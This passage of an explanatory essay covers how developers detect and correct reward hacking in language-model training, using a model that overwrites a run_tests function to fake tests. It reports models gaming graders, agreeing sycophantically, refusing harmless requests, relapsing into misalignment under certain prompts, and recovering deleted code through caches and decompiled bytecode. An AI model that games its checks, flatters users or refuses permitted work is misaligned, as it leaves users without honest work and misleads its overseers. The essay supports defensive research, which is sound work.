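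$$0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times 0.94}{500}+\frac{0.02\times 0.98}{500}} = 0.04 \pm 0.024$$

or about 1.6 to 6.4 points. The model very probably avoids tests more often than usage examples, but this doesn't mean the penalty is responsible. Tests take more work to write, so the model may always have skipped them more often. The developers therefore need the same measurement from a checkpoint saved just before they introduced the penalty. Here are three possible results from that checkpoint, each compared with the same 6% and 2% afterwards:

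| Avoidance before the penalty (tests, usage examples) | Difference before | Difference after | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2% | 0 points | 4 points | +4 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| 5%, 2% | 3 points | 4 points | +1 (−2.3 to 4.3) |
| 8%, 2% | 6 points | 4 points | −2 (−5.6 to 1.6) |

Only the first result is good evidence that the model began to avoid tests after the penalty. The intervals are wider than before because the earlier measurement has its own sampling error. Narrowing the first interval to ±2 points would take about 1,100 tasks. Giving both checkpoints the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt would usually narrow it too.

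The developers should also look at avoidance on the control requests. If it doubled from 5% to 10% on the tested requests and from 2% to 4% on the controls, the difference would grow from 3 to 6 points, but the model might just have become more reluctant to do any extra work.

The checkpoint from just before the penalty is an imperfect baseline. By then, the model has been earning reward for fake tests, so it may write more test code than it originally did, and some of the decline after the penalty could be a return to its original level. Training on problems that never call for tests could also reduce test writing, even without a penalty. To check for both, the developers can run the same test on the model from before reinforcement learning and on one trained for just as long without the loophole. They should also repeat the penalized run, since the confidence interval covers variation between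 prompts but not between training runs.

### One change, several explanations

Even if the penalty caused the change, the model may have learned only that graders penalize test code, and it might still write test code when it doesn't expect to be graded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, faced a similar ambiguity in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They wanted to know how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned the model on invented articles and textbooks that presented a chosen claim as true. A model trained on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python, might start using them to please the grader. It might also use them because it inferred that users want them, or because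 the documents made them more salient.

To separate these explanations, they trained two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the copies use the feature:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

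Both copies read about both features, so a general increase in salience should largely cancel out. The documents also describe the developer and the grader as having opposite preferences, so the model can't satisfy both. During a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the grader gap tended to grow, while gaps between other authorities stayed small.

The researchers also tried the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit rewards. That version had an average gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

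Developers could adapt this design to detect avoidance by penalizing the same exploit in two copies of a model. In one copy, the exploit would usually occur beside test code, and in the other, beside a different harmless feature. If only the first copy then wrote fewer tests for users, the link between test code and the exploit would be the likely cause. Developers could also give two copies opposite beliefs about whether graders reward tests and check whether their test-writing differs accordingly.

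The answer affects which repair will work. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes graders reward. A model that omits tests to please a grader might start writing them again in training, where honest tests now earn reward, but still leave them out elsewhere.

### Feedback at the faulty step

When credit is too coarse, the natural fix is to tell the model which step was wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to do this in rollouts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The developers choose a message in which the model could have done better and insert a short hint there. The model with the hint in its context serves as the teacher. For that message only, training moves the token probabilities the model produces without the hint towards those it produces with the hint. The ordinary reward still applies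 to the whole rollout.

In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. A hint that lists the available tools makes the wrong call less likely and a valid replacement more likely. Training then teaches the model to make the same choice without the hint.

Suppose the policy in the constructed case is about to fill in a test function and gives a fake test a probability of 70% and an honest one 30%. With a hint that tests should compare the program's output with known answers, the probabilities might become 5% and 95%. Unlike a penalty, the hint gives the policy a replacement for the fake test. If the decision to write a test function came in an earlier message, this feedback would not directly discourage it. A penalty on the whole rollout still would, so the developers would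 have to remove or reduce that penalty.

The hint could also teach the wrong lesson. A warning not to tamper with `run_tests` might make the hinted model write no tests at all, and training would then copy that behavior. Developers can check for this by sampling from the hinted model before training.

The method requires a way to locate the faulty message and a hint that the model already knows how to follow. Obtaining the teacher's probabilities also takes extra computation. Token-selective penalties such as NTHR need no hint, but they protect test code only if clean programs in the group contain it. Cursor applied its method to behaviours such as coding style and communication, but it published no comparison of results with and without the method, and no test on exploits or surface avoidance.

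### Honest examples that contain the feature

If nearly all the test code in a model's training is fake, more precise feedback won't determine whether the model learns to avoid fake tests or test code in general. The direct solution is to add tasks that require real tests, much as Xue and colleagues added matched harmless requests to reduce over-refusal.

Because the policy writes its own rollouts, the developers have to make honest tests pay. Suppose a required honest test earns $B$, a fake loses $P$, and leaving out the tests earns nothing. If a share $\varphi$ of the policy's tests are fake, writing tests earns more on average than leaving them out when

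$$B > \frac{\varphi P}{1-\varphi}$$

If two thirds of the tests are fake and the penalty is 1, an honest test has to earn more than 2 points. If only a tenth are fake, 0.11 points is enough. The new tasks should therefore work better if the policy trains on them before it discovers the exploit, or at least before the penalty reaches full strength.

Developers also need a way to grade the tests, such as running them on one correct program and several broken ones. The main drawbacks are that developers must write the tasks and use part of the training run on them. The evidence that matched examples help comes from research on refusals, and the studies of exploit penalties did not test such examples.

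### Removing a concept during training

If the developers can't collect enough honest examples, they could try to stop the model from using the surface feature while it learns. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this inside the model. The developers find a set of directions in the model's internal activity that represent an unwanted concept. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, training replaces each activity vector $h$ with

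$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

This removes the part of $h$ along those directions in both the forward and backward passes. The model has to learn the task without the concept, which becomes available again after training.

For the constructed case, the concept to remove would be "this is test code". But a fake test is also test code. If the model represents test code and fake tests in overlapping directions, removing the first would also remove information the model needs to recognize the exploit.

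*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared CAFT with several alternatives in nine setups. In each, the training examples combined a trait the model should learn with one it should not. For example, one dataset gave harmful advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned. On average, CAFT was worse than the best methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, although the confidence intervals were wide.

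CAFT requires access to the model's internals and a reliable way to find the concept, and it can weaken the wanted trait. The comparison used supervised training on example answers, so it did not test exploit penalties or surface avoidance.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting requests the unwanted behaviour during training but not afterwards. The idea is that if the prompt already produces the behaviour, training is less likely to make it the model's default. The method gave mixed results in the `run_tests` and *Countdown-Code* experiments.

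Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model only on programs that hard-coded the answer to one visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such programs (an inoculation prompt), the trained model produced more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than when they didn't. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote correct programs more often than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, worked much less well.

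They also tested the method on a shortcut, a case closer to surface avoidance. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict ratings from restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a high rating, and all others had a lower one. The test data reversed this relationship. When the training prompts stated that reviews in the ambiance category had higher ratings, the model relied on the shortcut much less. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead did much worse, so developers need to identify the right shortcut.

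By analogy, a prompt meant to prevent surface avoidance should request the shortcut ("avoid test code here") rather than the exploit. But a model that obeyed this prompt during reinforcement learning would write no tests, fake or honest, so there would be nothing to penalize. Wichers and colleagues suggest sampling rollouts with the ordinary prompt, then updating the model as if the prompt had contained the instruction. They left testing this in reinforcement learning to later work.

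According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation during production reinforcement learning reduced the broader misalignment caused by reward exploits by 75–90%. That result doesn't show whether the model kept doing useful work that resembled the exploit.

Reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' false claims, does not necessarily teach a model to correct those claims. Wichers and colleagues had found that inoculation made a model agree less often with wrong solutions to maths problems. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task to prevent shortcuts and also checked whether the model corrected the user. Placing the inoculation prompt after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, which would have looked like a success if only agreement had been measured. But the model genuinely corrected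 the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead, it refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning.

Inoculation can also suppress the wanted behaviour. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that a fixed prompt could tie everything the model learned to that prompt, so both good and bad traits weakened when the prompt was absent. In some setups, irrelevant prompts had a similar effect. Using thousands of rephrasings of the prompt often restored the wanted trait, but in most setups it also brought back some of the unwanted one. Each condition was run with only one random seed.

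This doesn't account for all of inoculation's benefit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts that elicit the unwanted trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. With a strong inoculation prompt, the share of misaligned answers fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models.

The suppressed behaviour may still return under other prompts. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with a prompt describing a malicious assistant. The models behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" brought back the misalignment, and "You write secure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but some benign-looking system prompts raised the rate significantly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts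 Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that the prompts most likely to bring back a behaviour put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. The result is correlational and covers two behaviours.

The method is easy to apply because it changes only the prompts, but developers must know the unwanted behaviour in advance and find wording that elicits it. In the sycophancy experiment by Wichers and colleagues, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the prompt much less effective. Inoculation also made two of their six models more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour when instructed to.

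If no prompt can elicit the behaviour, an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of additional weights, might. Riché and colleagues first trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then attached it while the model learned the main task and removed it afterwards. The basic version led to far fewer unexpected relapses than inoculation prompts but also preserved less of the wanted trait. No published work has tested either form of inoculation on surface avoidance after an exploit penalty.

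### Penalizing features of a learned reward

Developers could identify what a flawed reward favours and penalize only that, rather than whole outputs. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *IR³* by working backwards from the trained model. They collect responses from before and after reinforcement learning and train a new reward model to pick out the later ones, so its scores approximate what the training rewarded. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, to split each score into contributions from those features.

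To find the features behind an exploit, they use 100–500 labelled examples of it. For each feature, they compare its average contribution in those examples, $\bar H_i$, with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in ordinary data:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The method flags any feature that raises the reward in the exploit examples and has an $H_i$ above 2. Its most effective version then rewards the remaining features and subtracts the flagged ones.

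Many of the flagged features are superficial. In a model that had become too cautious, the 19 flagged features were refusal templates, hedging and phrases about safety. In one that wrote too much, the 22 flagged features included caveats and list-like padding. A caveat can be padding in one answer and necessary in another, so penalizing every caveat could cause the failure that developers want to avoid.

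The selection rule would also struggle with the constructed case. In the example with 1,000 rollouts, test code appears in 95% of exploits and 10% of all programs. If one feature marks test code and contributes a fixed amount whenever it appears, its mean is 0.1 of that amount and its standard deviation is 0.3, so

$$H = \frac{0.95-0.10}{0.30} \approx 2.8$$

A feature that marked only the exploit would score 3.0. This score and the test-code feature's score both exceed the threshold, so the method would penalize test code along with the exploit. Comparing exploits with honest programs that contain tests, instead of with ordinary data, would better distinguish the exploit from test code.

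The results for refusals are more encouraging. The penalty reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. If needless refusal is the exploit and refusal wording is the surface feature, the model kept using the feature when it was appropriate. This is some of the best evidence that a penalty on superficial features can preserve their proper use, although Beigi and colleagues did not design the experiment to test for surface avoidance. They did not report a similar check for useful caveats or lists.

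Leaving the flagged features out of the reward instead of penalizing them lowered needless refusals to 10.8%. Developers could accept that smaller improvement to reduce the risk of surface avoidance. Either version requires the labelled examples and roughly 20–50 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Closing the loophole

When a penalty means that declining a task earns more reward than attempting it, developers can sometimes remove the need for the penalty. In the constructed case, they could run `run_tests` in a separate process that the model's program can't reach. Redefining the function would then not affect the reward. With no monitor to flag honest work, an honest attempt could never earn less than declining.

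Closing the loophole doesn't immediately undo what the policy has learned. In the first example, with eight programs, a protected grader would give the two overwriting programs zero if they didn't solve the problem. The penalty also gave them zero, so the update would be the same. Training would keep discouraging test functions as long as programs with them fail more often than others. Closing the loophole before the policy finds it avoids this, as does returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread.

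Filtering out exploits may not work as well as removing the loophole that allows them. Wang, Pham and colleagues used their detector to choose which of a model's own answers to train it on. This narrowed but didn't close the performance gap between a model trained with the loophole and one trained without it.

Developers first have to find the loophole, which becomes harder as models improve. Cursor created training tasks by deleting a feature from a codebase and asking Composer 2.5 to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring agents but did not say how it responded.

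Reading caches and inspecting compiled code can be useful when a user's project is poorly documented. A penalty might make the model reluctant to do either, but deleting the cache from the training environment would not. Deleting it takes engineering time and, if the policy has already learned the exploit, requires repeating part of the training run. The `run_tests` experiments included runs without the loophole but did not measure whether users still received honest tests.

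Some exploits can't be fixed this way. If a reward model favours flattering or padded answers, the developers can't isolate it from the text it has to score. They have to improve the reward model or accept some form of penalty. Either way, they need to check whether the trained model can still be kind or thorough when a user needs it.
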